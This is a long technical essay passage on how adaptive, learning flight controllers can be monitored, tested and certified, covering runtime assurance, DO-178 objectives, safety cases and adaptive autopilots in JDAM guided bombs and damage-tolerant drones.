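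The West Virginia University group, whose stability monitors tracked the first-generation learning network, also checked the data going into it. Liu and colleagues used support vector data description, which draws the smallest sphere around examples of normal flight. A new data point is unfamiliar if it falls outside the sphere. Normal flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the method first replaces plain distance with a similarity score, exp(−*d*²/*s*²), where *d* is the distance between two points and *s* is a chosen width. This lets the boundary bend around the data.

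The group drew the boundary from 800 data points recorded during 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. It then simulated flights in which a failure occurred after five seconds. The data moved outside the boundary when the left stabilator stuck, and further outside when half of the right aileron was missing, so the detector's score reflected the severity of the damage in these two cases.

The original calculation was too slow to run in flight, because its running time grew with the cube of the number of data points. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) split the data into parts and combined the results, so that the running time grew roughly with that number to the power 1.5. The thesis also defines a validity index for the network's outputs, which falls where the network has had little data.

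An unfamiliar input may be harmless. Forty seconds of flight cannot include every gust and manoeuvre that a healthy aircraft meets, so a tight boundary would produce false alarms, and a loose one would miss more real failures. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* partly addresses this problem by using how long the unfamiliar data last, and how unfamiliar they are, to separate passing disturbances from failures. The larger difficulty is what to do after an alarm. Liu and colleagues propose blocking unreliable data from the network, which makes sense for a broken sensor, but if a wing is broken, the network needs to learn from the unfamiliar data.

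Instead of relying on these indirect signs, a monitor could measure the stability margins directly. On the F-15, Bosworth did this after the flight from recordings of deliberate stick movements. Measuring them in flight would take time, because the software needs several cycles of motion at each frequency it checks. If a cycle near the critical frequency lasts 1.26 seconds, as in the first section's example, three cycles take almost four seconds, and the weights may change during that time. The pilot or the computer would also have to shake an aircraft that might already be damaged.

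### Searching for failures on the ground

Engineers search for problems mostly in simulation, before flight. A tool called ANCT, which Jacklin and colleagues describe, runs a simulated controller through either every combination of the chosen inputs and settings or random combinations (Monte Carlo simulation). It scores each run against pass and fail criteria.

Random runs find common problems but often miss rare ones. If one combination in a thousand is unstable, a thousand random runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing the instability. If instability occurs only when eight uncertain quantities, such as weight, balance and actuator speed, are each in the worst tenth of their range, one random run in 100 million would encounter it.

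RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation) searches for such corners by moving, at each step, in the direction in which stability falls fastest. In the example with eight quantities, the engineer could run the starting case and eight variations, each with one quantity slightly changed. From the nine results, the engineer could work out which combined change reduces stability fastest. Twenty such steps would take 180 runs and could reach a corner that random sampling would almost never find.

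The search can also miss an instability. If stability first improves and then collapses as some quantity changes, a search that always moves towards less stability will turn away from the collapse. Starting from many random points reduces this risk, and engineers can do this by using RASCLE within a Monte Carlo study. The search covers only the quantities that engineers include, and the simulator may be wrong about damaged aircraft. A learning controller makes the search harder, because it should also cover the controller's weights and the history that produced them.

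A model checker, by contrast, can explore every state that a program can reach and report any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule, such as "the network never engages with the landing gear down". Model checking suits software that moves between a finite number of modes. Rockwell Collins used it to check the mode logic of a flight guidance system for business and regional jets in less than an hour. Jacklin puts the upper limit for model checking at around 10¹²⁰ states. The F-15's experimental system would have been a good candidate because it had about 450 test configurations, and engaging it could take up to 14 switch and button presses.

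A learning loop has no finite list of states, because its weights and the aircraft's motion vary continuously. Engineers can round the values to a coarse grid, as researchers did for a robotic vehicle, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that if the grid is too coarse, the checker will probably miss important states. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) avoids the grid. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and the guarantee as formulas with adjustable numbers, then used an algebra program to find values for which the guarantee holds in every case the assumptions allow. He verified one adaptive control method for adverse flight conditions this way. As with a Lyapunov proof, the result applies to the real aircraft only if the aircraft meets the assumptions.

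Jacklin and colleagues expect certification to need a combination of analysis, tools and simulation, but concede that nobody knows how much confidence a combination adds. A certifier who used all of these tools together would therefore still be unable to quantify the confidence they provide.

### Whether a monitor can excuse an unverified learner

The F-15 approach suggests that if a simple monitor can always disconnect the network and a trusted controller can always take over, perhaps only the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller need full verification. This is attractive because the floating limiter has only a few stored values in each axis, which engineers can test thoroughly, while the network has 23 weights that change throughout the flight. NASA justified its flights this way. Burken and Larson state that verification rested on limiting the size of the single computer's inputs.

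The safety limit for civil aircraft is hard to meet even with a monitor. Suppose the network produces a dangerous command once in 100,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. A dangerous command then reaches the surfaces once in 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Nobody knows the failure rate of the unverified software, which this calculation requires. NASA avoided needing that rate by assuming that a hardover could occur at any time and showing that the aircraft would survive it. That works for sudden faults, but the engineers had no similar result for gradual, incorrect learning. The monitor also has to be independent of what it checks. On the F-15, all the monitor's inputs came from duplicated sources except the sideslip angle and the network's own command.

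The argument also depends on the fallback being able to fly the aircraft. The F-15 tests met this condition easily because the failures were simulated in software, so disengaging the network gave the pilot an aircraft with every surface working. Real damage would remain after the network disengaged, and the fallback might not be able to control the aircraft. In Bosworth's margin measurements, the F-15 was close to instability without the network under the most severe foreplane failures.

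If the fallback can fly the damaged aircraft, the network only improves the handling, and the safety case does not need it. Otherwise the aircraft depends on the network, which must then be verified itself. Designers can still make the weaker claim that a monitored network does no harm to a healthy aircraft and gives a badly damaged one a chance it would not otherwise have. That chance may be worth having, but a manufacturer could not count it when calculating the aircraft's safety.

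A false trip briefly disturbs a healthy aircraft, but it could cause a crash if only the network can control the aircraft. Designers can widen the window to reduce false trips, but a real hardover would then produce a larger jolt.

The handover can also be dangerous. In the retrim example, the network eventually supplies 120 degrees per second squared to balance a jammed surface. If that correction fades out over one second and nothing replaces it, the nose will be rotating at 60 degrees per second by then. To prevent this, the conventional laws would have to supply the same correction within that second. NASA kept the stabilator failures to 4 degrees or less partly because Bomben and colleagues expected larger ones to cause excessive disturbances if the system disengaged.

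### Runtime assurance as a standard

ASTM International standardised the arrangement, which it calls runtime assurance, as F3269 in 2017. The first edition covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. A complex function that the developer cannot fully verify runs alongside a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The developer verifies the other parts to the level that the hazard requires, and the monitor switches to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits.

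The F-15's network, floating limiter and conventional control laws fit this description closely. The standard suits uncrewed aircraft particularly well, because their recovery function can be as simple as landing immediately or opening a parachute. A passenger airliner needs a recovery function that can fly it to a runway, and doing that after severe damage is the problem the adaptive controller was meant to solve.

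## Where the DO-178 objectives stop fitting

If an airliner's safety depends on a learning controller rather than on a monitor and a fallback, the manufacturer has to meet the DO-178 objectives for the controller itself. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a survey of adaptive and intelligent algorithms written for NASA, points out that civil certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Unlike a gain schedule, a controller that learns in flight does not meet that condition. Many DO-178 objectives do not depend on it, and two studies went through the standard to find those that do.

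### Six topics out of twenty-five

In 2008 Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive software. The others, such as source code, problem reports and configuration records, take much the same work for any controller. The six are:

- **Performance requirements.** The requirement for a fixed controller can be a gain margin of 2, but that figure has no clear meaning while the gains are changing. The developer also has to decide whether the adaptive part is always on or starts only when the pilot asks for it. Jacklin thought a pilot-operated system might qualify for a less demanding safety category. The example was an autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of bank. It won approval as part of the autopilot, but it does not learn.
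- **Software requirements.** Each requirement has to be testable, and "learn the correct weights" often is not. If two sensors on a wing always give the same reading, weights of 1 and 3 produce the same output as weights of 2 and 2. A test that compared the weights with one "true" set would fail a network that works.
- **The verification plan.** Code reviews and traceability checks still apply. The plan also has to show that the learning reaches a good answer in time, and there is no approved plan to copy. Jacklin suggested testing the learning rule by itself on an invented aircraft with one known solution, which would at least show that it works under ideal conditions.
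- **Test cases and procedures.** DO-178B expects developers to justify each test and set its pass mark before they write the code. Engineers who tune the adaptation gain by trial and error cannot do that.
- **Life-cycle data.** These are the records of how the developer produced the software. Engineers who tune a controller on a desktop simulator tend to document the version that worked and lose the record of the ones that did not. A certifier then cannot see why the settings have the values they do.
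- **The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification.** This document depends on the other five and also lacks a precedent. Jacklin hoped that NASA's Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which later flew the simpler laws on the F/A-18, would help supply one.

The gap is larger than six out of 25 suggests. For example, Jacklin marked the verification results as no harder, but those results depend on the quality of the test cases.

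Redundancy is also difficult to use with learning controllers. Developers of critical software often write two versions that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Jacklin points out that two learning controllers could reach the same end state by different routes and disagree along the way. If one retrimmed a damaged aircraft mostly with the tail and the other mostly with the ailerons, comparing them would indicate a fault even though both were working.

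### One controller, objective by objective

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that adaptive systems vary too much for a general answer, so they checked the DO-178 objectives against one example. The example controller compares the aircraft's response with a model and updates its own parameters. It starts using the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a detected failure. They required each parameter to stay within a preset range that guarantees stability.

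The researchers left out gain schedules and frozen networks, which ordinary methods can handle. They also left out algorithms that evolve by random search or rewrite their own code, which are very hard to model. This made their task easier, but they still ran out of resources before they could determine whether some DO-178 objectives posed special difficulties.

Several objectives looked no harder to meet than usual, including following coding standards and keeping separate programs from interfering with each other. The hardest concerned testing.

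**Expected results.** Before running a test, the developer has to write down the output that correct software would produce. With a fixed gain, this takes one multiplication. Given a pseudo-control of 8, the one-weight network that learned to compensate for a half-strength elevator should output 0 before the failure, −1.6 when its weight passes −0.2 during learning, and −4 once the weight reaches −0.5. The tester therefore needs to know the weight and whether learning has finished.

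Wilkinson and colleagues propose calculating the expected results from a mathematical model of the controller. A developer could also specify a property instead of a number, such as that the pitch rate must come within 1 degree per second of the reference model's within two seconds. That test works for any weights, but the tester still has to choose the starting weights.

Normal-range tests use inputs that the software should meet in service. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as an impossible sensor reading, partly to expose unintended functions. In a learning controller, the result of each test could change with the weights, and an unintended function can exist for some weights and not for others. The F-15's pitch network learned to cancel the pitching that rolls produced, which spoiled the roll response. Tracing the code back to its requirements would not have revealed the problem,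 because neither the requirements nor the code specified this behavior.

Tests can achieve full structural coverage of a neural network while examining little of its behaviour. The central calculation multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. It contains no decisions, so a single test runs all of it. If the software also limits a weight to between −5 and 5, three tests with weights of −6, 3 and 6 exercise both limits and satisfy even the Level A rule for those decisions. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, although the developer would have examined the aircraft's behaviour at only three weights. Coverage is a useful warning for ordinary software because untested behaviour often comes from untested code, but most of a network's behaviour depends on its stored numbers.

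**Worst-case timing.** The software has to finish each cycle's calculations before the next cycle begins. A network of fixed size does the same multiplications whatever its weights are, so its timing hardly changes, but the F-15's first learning network could add nodes. If checking each node took 10 microseconds and the controller ran 80 times a second, 100 nodes would take 1 millisecond of the 12.5 available, and 1,250 nodes would take all of it. Wilkinson and colleagues would set limits on computing resources in the requirements and monitor their use in flight. Timing is the easiest of these four problems to solve because a cap on the number of nodes sets a definite worst case to test, though a network at its cap can no longer add detail.

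### Deterministic, with weights nobody knows in advance

Most adaptive flight controllers are deterministic, though these difficulties are often blamed on non-determinism, and Jacklin describes adaptive controllers as non-deterministic. Wilkinson and colleagues note that their example is deterministic once the starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. Given the same weights and the same sensor readings in the same order, the software gives the same outputs.

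Some software varies from run to run because several parts of the program run at the same time and share memory, and they can access that memory in a different order each time. This can happen in a fixed controller too, and designers know how to prevent it from affecting the output.

Apparent randomness in adaptive software usually comes from differences in flight history. Two aircraft of the same type can leave the factory with identical software and respond differently to the same stick movement an hour later, because one has been flying in another aircraft's wake. An engineer with full recordings of the flights could reproduce either response exactly, but those recordings don't exist before delivery.

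*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May et al., 2007), a University of York study that the US military funded for NASA, compares a network's code to an engine that carries out learned rules. A developer could build the engine to DO-178 Level A and prove that it works as specified, yet still not know what the rules would make the aircraft do.

To deal with unknown weights, developers have to limit the weights or analyse what the aircraft does across the whole range of possible weights. Making the code more repeatable would fix randomness but leave the weights unknown.

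### How many tests it would take

Jacklin gives the example of three parameters that can each take five values. Trying every combination takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 simulation runs. (The paper gives 243, which is 3⁵ instead of 5³.) If the three parameters were airspeed, altitude and weight, the tester would need all 125 runs before varying anything in the controller.

The total grows quickly with the number of weights:

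| What varies, at five values each | Simulation runs |
|---|---|
| 3 parameters | 125 |
| 23 weights, as in the second-generation F-15 system | about 12 million billion |
| 60 weights | about 10⁴² |

A computer running a million simulations a second would need nearly 400 years to test the 23 weights, and no conceivable computer would be fast enough to test 60. Both cases cover only constant weights at a single flight condition.

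Relying on flight hours to show that the controller is safe is no better. If a controller fails on average once in a billion hours, the chance of no failure in *T* billion hours is e^(−*T*). That chance is 37 per cent for one billion hours, so a failure-free record of that length is weak evidence, and 5 per cent for three billion. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours therefore needs about three billion failure-free hours. A change to the software would restart the count.

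The same calculation applies to a gain schedule, but its developer can rely on development assurance instead. Development assurance is weaker for adaptive software because two of its main parts, expected results and coverage, are harder to establish.

### How the gap varies with the algorithm

Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted adaptive and intelligent algorithms into categories because each category has different certification gaps. For each kind of algorithm that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, the table lists the assumption behind DO-178 that it strains or violates.

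| Algorithm | What can change in flight | Assumption in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Nothing | Developers can trace each part of the design to a requirement |
| Estimator of a few parameters within a preset range | The estimates | Testers know the exact values in use |
| Online-learning network of fixed size | The weights | Testers know the correct output, and code coverage shows when testing is complete |
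| Network that adds nodes | The weights and the size | The same two, and the worst-case computing time is known |
| Software that reassigns its own code or computing resources | The program or its schedule | The program that flies is the one the developer tested |
| Genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions by random search | The solution itself | The software reliably produces an acceptable answer |

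Wilkinson and colleagues see little danger in an estimator that only improves efficiency, if it has a safe range and a fixed fallback value. If the estimate feeds a control law, an error can reduce the stability margin even when the estimate stays inside the safe range. A controller that reconfigures itself after severe damage may have neither a known safe range nor a fallback, so its approval might depend entirely on analysis done before delivery. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone would propose a genetic algorithm for civil aircraft.

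### Is compliance enough?

In July 2005, at a NASA and FAA conference in Norfolk, Virginia, V. Santhanam gave a talk whose title asked whether adaptive flight control software could be certified to Level A of DO-178B. Jacklin cites the talk when reporting that some developers believe their existing methods can satisfy every guideline. Jacklin accepted that these developers could write all the required documents, but thought officials would struggle to judge the documents without an earlier approval. The example of three tests and 100 per cent coverage supports Jacklin's concern, because a developer could fully meet the coverage objective and still know very little about the aircraft.

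Rushby (2008) argued in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* that it is unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way of writing software and apply DO-178B to it. The specification for an adaptive controller deliberately omits part of its behaviour, so there is less for the code to match.

Rushby added that even software developed under rigorous standards can be unsafe. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run low. Both of the aircraft's fuel-control computers had faults, and the logic that compared them gave control to one that could not send its commands. The backup stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure.

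Rushby's alternative was a safety case, in which the manufacturer states explicit safety claims, supplies evidence, and gives an argument linking the two. Independent assessors then examine the case. British rules for air traffic systems and defence equipment already used this method. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) contrasts it with standards that prescribe the evidence but leave the claim unstated. For instance, it is hard to say whether the Level A coverage rule is meant to show good testing or good requirements.

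The York group sketched what the claims might be for an adaptive flight controller:

1. In normal flight, it behaves like a conventional controller, or closely enough that the aircraft flies just as well.
2. The same is true in abnormal conditions that a conventional controller could survive.
3. It is safe in some conditions that a conventional controller could not survive.
4. Its responses to damage never interfere with the first two.

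The F/A-18's basic and damped laws support the first claim because they kept a healthy aircraft at Level 1, but the extended law did not keep it there. The F-15 results count against the second claim because the early network made the aircraft harder to fly in several tasks that the baseline controller handled well. Alexander and colleagues called their scheme tentative because nobody had yet written a safety case for an adaptive flight controller.

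Rushby also doubted whether assessors could tell a sound safety case from a flawed one. Real cases are long, and John Knight of the University of Virginia had found errors in several published examples. A prescriptive standard at least sets a minimum. Jacklin similarly cautioned that following every best practice does not prove a system safe, but noted that software could also satisfy DO-178B and be unsafe. These doubts are therefore a better reason to use a safety case alongside the standard's minimum than to avoid one.

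Rushby thought the safety argument would depend on when the controller adapts. If it adapts all the time, the manufacturer needs strong evidence that it is safe for any weights it might learn, so that learning affects only performance. If it adapts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, the standard of proof might be lower, but the switch into adaptive mode becomes critical.

False alarms that switch on the adaptive mode could do more harm than the mode prevents. Suppose that in 10 million flights, one aircraft suffers damage that only the adaptive mode can handle, and the mode starts by mistake on ten healthy aircraft. The mode could save one aircraft, but if more than one in ten of the false starts ended in a crash, the system would lose more aircraft than it saved. Real emergencies are also hard to recognise. In May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 went out of control and rolled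 at more than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft's fault-detection logic rejected that reading as implausible and reset the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. In later slides, Rushby called automatic switching "impossible to certify in my view" and expected that pilots would never use a manual switch.

The US Air Force considered the problem in terms of cost. Its project on the verification and validation of intelligent and adaptive control systems (VVIACS) studied what future military aircraft would need for flight certification. In *Validation & Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems*, Tallant, Bose and colleagues (2005) expected that whether such controllers entered service would ultimately depend on affordable verification. On that view, a method that takes years for each aircraft type would be of little use, even if it works in principle.

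### The 2016 answer and its two missing techniques

Wilkinson and colleagues argued that the main problem lies in the requirements. DO-178 starts from requirements that the aircraft's system designers supply and takes them to be correct and complete. If the designers first work out which properties make an adaptive controller safe, and write them in a form that engineers can verify, the software developer has something definite to check. Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj had reached the same conclusion for NASA in 2013 in *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*. The 2016 study lists five safety objectives for the whole system:

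1. The learning is stable and converges. Developers establish this before flight, using stability proofs among other methods, and write down the assumptions and the longest acceptable learning time.
2. The learning remains stable and convergent in operation. Monitors watch for broken assumptions, and limits keep the weights and inputs within known ranges.
3. The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
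4. Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt. The software fades from one controller to the other, and the network may start learning before it takes control.
5. The controller does not adapt to noise, or drift away from a good solution when the aircraft's motion carries too little information.

These objectives match failures that had already happened. The X-15's gain changer would not have met the fifth objective, because electrical noise drove its gains down. The F/A-18's damped law would not have met it either, because its parameter drifted in another aircraft's wake.

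Wilkinson and colleagues saw no need for a major change in the rules. DO-178C and its supplements already let developers replace some testing with formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) and analysis of models. They also recommended adding structured safety cases to the industry's guide for safety assessment. They therefore accepted much of Rushby's proposal, but put the safety case before DO-178 in the process instead of replacing DO-178 with it.

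The York group had less faith in formal methods because it is hard to build a formal model that accurately matches both the software and its operating conditions. Both positions are reasonable for different claims, since a proof can show that the code never lets a weight pass its limit, but can show that a damaged aircraft is flyable only if someone has an accurate model of the damage. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledged that some of the analysis tools did not exist and recommended trying the method on a real controller, such as an L1 design. Their conclusion that the rules could stay as they were is therefore a judgement about the framework, as nobody had yet shown that a developer could produce the evidence.

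They named two techniques they needed and could not find. The first is a way to divide the learned state space into equivalence classes. In ordinary testing, these are groups of inputs that the software treats alike, so one test can stand for the whole group. If the elevator command must never exceed 20 degrees in either direction, there are three classes: commands below −20, between the limits, and above 20. A few tests, including some at the boundaries, are enough.

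The F-15 shows why weights are harder to group into safe and unsafe classes. Its pitch, roll and yaw networks had 7, 6 and 10 weights. Testing each network separately at five values per weight would take just under 10 million runs, which is practical. But the roll oscillation involved two networks. The pitch network's weight on the roll command did harm only because the matching weight in the roll network was too small, so the same pitch weight can be safe or unsafe depending on a weight in another network. Testing all three networks together at only the two extreme values of every weight would take about 8 million runs, but the worst combination may not lie at the extremes.

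The second missing technique is a measure of how much of the learned state space the tests have covered, comparable to structural coverage for code. A program has a finite number of statements, so a tester knows when every one has run, but weights vary continuously and have no such end point. Even on the coarse grid of five values, the 10 million separate runs would cover less than a billionth of the combinations, and engineers have no accepted rule for how much coverage would be enough.

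## Adaptive control in guided bombs and unmanned military aircraft

Boeing put a learning controller into production on a guided bomb while civil developers still had no accepted way to test one. Wilkinson and colleagues list missile guidance among the fields where adaptive systems had already worked well. Learning to control a guided bomb is much easier than learning to control a damaged airliner, and the controller is also much easier to approve.

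### New noses on old bombs

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one by adding a tail section with movable fins, a satellite-navigation receiver and inertial sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The JDAM Revolution*, the US Air Force learned in the 1991 Gulf War that bad weather and blowing sand could foil laser designators. The service made JDAM a pilot programme for acquisition reform, which gave its managers unusual freedom.

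Versions of the kit fit bombs of several sizes, including the 2,000-pound MK-84 and the 500-pound MK-82, and the services later wanted extra sensors on the nose. Changing the bomb's size or adding sensors changes how the air turns it. Air pushing on the tail turns the nose back towards the oncoming air, air pushing on the front of the body turns it away, and the bomb's stability is the difference between the two effects. Suppose that for each degree of angle of attack, the tail supplies a restoring acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared and the front takes away 6, leaving 4. If a new seeker raises the 6 to 8, only 2 is left, so a one-third increase in the front's effect halves the bomb's stability.

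Engineers would normally measure the new shape in a wind tunnel and recompute the gains for each speed and angle. That takes time, and a kit has to be cheap. Boeing made its first kits with a laser seeker in response to an urgent request from commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Air Force ordered 600 of them for $28 million in May 2007, or about $47,000 each, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the first deliveries in April 2008.

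### A fixed controller with a learning term on top

Lavretsky (2024), a Boeing engineer, explains in the course *Adaptive Control* why the two kinds of control are combined. Adaptive control copes better with unknowns that stay constant or change slowly, while a fixed controller designed with generous margins copes better with gusts, rapid changes and dynamics missing from the model. Lavretsky therefore recommends a fixed controller with an adaptive term added to its output. This design suits the unknown effect of a new nose, because the nose does not change between release and impact.

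Boeing designed the fixed part with optimal control, the method also used to compute the F-15's Riccati gains. A full optimal controller needs a measurement of every variable in the model, including the angle of attack, and a bomb kit has no vane to measure that. Wise and Lavretsky, in *Robust and Adaptive Control Theory Workshop*, describe projective controllers that Boeing flew on JDAM and on the X-45A, an unmanned aircraft. A projective controller uses only the available measurements, and its gains are chosen so that the most important parts of the motion match those of the full optimal design.

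The bomb with the new nose shows how the two parts share the work. Let *r* be the commanded angle of attack and α the actual one, and suppose that each degree of fin adds an acceleration of 10. (For simplicity, the example treats α as known.) The designers want a total restoring acceleration of 36 for each degree, so they set the fin angle to

3.6*r* − 3.2α

plus a damping term, which does not affect where the bomb settles. With the old nose, the bomb's own 4 and the controller's 32 make 36. With the new nose they make 34, and a command for 5 degrees produces 5.3. The fixed controller alone has reduced a halving of the stability to an error of 6 per cent.

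The adaptive term adds *w*α to the fin angle, with *w* starting at zero. Lavretsky gives a learning rule for roll, and the same form in pitch is

*w*′ = −γα(α − α*ₘ*)

where α*ₘ* is the reference model's angle and γ is the adaptation gain. While the bomb sits at 5.3 degrees instead of 5, the product on the right is negative and *w* falls. It stops at −0.2, which supplies the missing 2. With γ at 0.05, the weight covers 95 per cent of that distance in about eight seconds.

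At a 5-degree angle of attack, the correction is 1 degree of fin once the learning is complete, so the designers could limit the adaptive term to 2 degrees. If the learning failed on a bomb with the old nose and drove the term to its limit, the angle of attack would be wrong by about half a degree. With a 20-degree limit, the error would be more than 5 degrees. But the limit also restricts how much the learning can help. A nose large enough to make the bomb unstable, so that the air added 2 for each degree instead of resisting, would need a correction of 3 degrees of fin. The 2-degree limit would leave that bomb at 5.3 degrees again.

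Boeing also tried the arrangement on NASA's remotely piloted model airliner in September 2010. In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky report flying the same fixed controller with and without the learning term. This comparison isolates the effect of learning, which most of the L1 flights on the same model did not do.

### From test drops to production

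The work on guided bombs continued the research behind the X-36. Boeing, the Air Force's munitions laboratory and a small company called Guided Systems Technologies collaborated on it, and Calise took part. Corban, Calise and colleagues reported a flight test of an adaptive autopilot for guided munitions in 2002, and the Boeing engineers Sharma, Wise and Lavretsky reported further flight tests in 2006.

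Two versions reached production, the 2,000-pound MK-84 and the 500-pound MK-82 with the laser seeker. *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (Hovakimyan, 2012) lists both as "in production" on a timeline adapted from one by Boeing's Kevin Wise. The claim therefore comes from the manufacturer, although Boeing had little reason to invent it.

Before the first deliveries of the laser kit, F-15E and F-16 fighters dropped production units at the Navy's range at China Lake, California. Boeing said the drops showed the bomb could destroy targets moving at up to 70 miles per hour. The drops tested the whole weapon, including its seeker and guidance, so they do not show how much of the accuracy came from learning.

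The estimate of savings also comes from Boeing. Hovakimyan quotes $8 million to $10 million for avoided wind-tunnel work, about a third of the first order for laser kits, so the saving would matter to a programme of that size. Boeing still used wind tunnels for a later change to the bomb. In August 2012 it announced that it had finished wind-tunnel tests of a JDAM for the Royal Australian Air Force with folding wings, which were to triple the bomb's range to more than 40 miles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A learning rule can correct the autopilot of such a bomb, but designers cannot use it to find out how far the bomb will glide or whether it will fall cleanly away from the aircraft. The saving is most believable for a modest change, such as a new nose on a bomb that Boeing already understood.

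Bryson and Gruenwald (2022), in *Automated Gain-Scheduling Approach for Three-Loop Autopilot*, a report from the US Army's research laboratory, shortened the design cycle for guided projectiles without learning in flight, by automating the tuning of the gain schedule. Every gain is known before launch, but the method still needs a model of the projectile's aerodynamics, whereas the adaptive term can make up for errors in the model.

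### The X-45A

Boeing's X-45A was a stealthy unmanned aircraft for attacking air defences. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*, it first flew in May 2002, and one of the two aircraft hit a ground target with an inert guided weapon in April 2004.

The X-45A flew with fixed projective control laws. Boeing also designed adaptive versions for the X-45A and its larger successor, the X-45C, but Hovakimyan's timeline appears to list this work as simulation. The Pentagon ended the programme before the X-45C flew. The X-45A is therefore evidence that Boeing trusted the fixed part of the JDAM design on a much more expensive aircraft, but it provided no flight experience with the adaptive part.

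### The F/A-18 model that lost part of its wing

Damage is harder to handle than a new nose because the change comes suddenly and can be very large. Athena Technologies, which made flight control units for drones, worked on this problem for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its test aircraft was a jet-powered scale model of an F/A-18 that flew itself from take-off to landing. Rockwell Collins bought Athena in April 2008, and the most detailed account of the work comes from one of its engineers, Gavrilets (2008), in *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*.

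In April 2007 the model released its right aileron in flight and then landed. A year later it flew twice, ejecting 41 per cent of its right wing's area moment on one flight and 60 per cent on the other. Area moment counts each piece of wing in proportion to its distance from the root, so a wing of constant width loses 60 per cent of its area moment when it loses its outer 37 per cent. DARPA (2008) announced the loss of "the majority of the right wing". This is accurate for the wing's leverage in roll but probably overstates the missing area.

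Two pieces of software dealt with the damage. A supervisory controller changed the angle at which the aircraft met the air, so that the body and the remaining surfaces produced the missing forces, and it took the load off ailerons that had reached their limit. Gavrilets says it took about one second to regain control. An adaptive controller then raised the gain until the aircraft's response matched the reference model's. This took about a minute according to Gavrilets, and "the next few minutes" according to DARPA.

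On the flight with 60 per cent damage, the adaptive controller raised the inner-loop gain by 40 per cent, and the typical error in bank angle fell from 4.1 degrees to 2.4. The model stayed within a metre of the runway's centreline during the last part of its approach. When engineers briefly switched off the supervisory controller, the model rolled to a 90-degree bank and lost height.

The supervisory controller therefore saved the aircraft, and the gradual adjustment of the gain improved the flying afterwards. According to a NASA chart that Hovakimyan reproduces, control action within two to four seconds of a failure is critical, so a gain that needs a minute to adjust is too slow. Dave Vos, who ran the work at Rockwell Collins, told FlightGlobal that the design was 99 per cent deterministic, by which he meant it had the predictable stability margins a civil authority would expect. The adaptive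 1 per cent did "fine tuning", and Vos said the company could easily leave it out.

The company's simulations had worse results than its flights. With varying wind and turbulence, every simulated aircraft survived 20 per cent damage, but one in ten was lost at 30 per cent. If those figures refer to area, losing 30 per cent of a wing of constant width removes about half of its area moment, which is close to the damage in the 2008 flights. With a loss rate of one in ten, two flights in a row would both land safely 81 per cent of the time.

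Rockwell Collins reported further successes in 2010, including a landing after the model had ejected 80 per cent of its right wing. It then moved the software to an operational drone, the Army's RQ-7B Shadow, and tested it that autumn at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the company's account in sUAS News, *DARPA, U.S. Army and Rockwell Collins release video of damage tolerance control* (2011), the Shadow lost 20 inches of wing, flew with an aileron locked fully up, and glided with its engine stopped, landing automatically each time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Targets Aircraft Survivability* describes the military aims as surviving hostile fire and mechanical failure. All these reports come from the maker or its sponsor, and they describe demonstrations rather than service use.

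### Why a military service could approve it

A military service approves its own equipment and can decide that a risk is worth taking. In the US Defense Department, engineers rank each remaining hazard by severity and likelihood, and a higher-ranked hazard needs a more senior official to accept it. Jacklin observes that the military might tolerate some failures of an adaptive controller over restricted airspace, while failures in civil airspace are unacceptable. An airliner's maker cannot accept a risk this way on behalf of the passengers.

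Guided bombs also fly for much less time than civil aircraft. If each flight lasts about a minute, the whole first order of 600 laser kits would spend ten hours in the air. If the learning caused one drop in a thousand to miss, a commander might hardly notice among the other causes of a miss, but the rate would be 0.06 failures per flight hour, or 60 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft.

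A short flight also leaves less time for weights to drift. In the earlier example of a weight that drifted towards −10 in steady flight, the weight would reach only −2.6 after one minute but come within 5 per cent of −10 after ten. Each bomb can start from the same weights, and nothing it learns passes to another bomb. Engineers can therefore simulate complete histories of learning, from release to impact. A computer that runs 100 times faster than real time could simulate a million one-minute drops in a week. The same computer would need 11 years to simulate a million ten-hour airline flights, even if the controller's weights were reset after each landing.

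A guided bomb carries no people and is destroyed in normal use, so it avoids the main hazard in civil certification, the loss of an aircraft with people aboard. But a bomb that steers wrongly can kill people it was not aimed at, and just after release it could strike the aircraft that dropped it. Designers can reduce the second danger by holding the learning term at zero until the bomb has fallen clear. A small cargo drone also carries no people, so it shares part of the bomb's advantage over an airliner.

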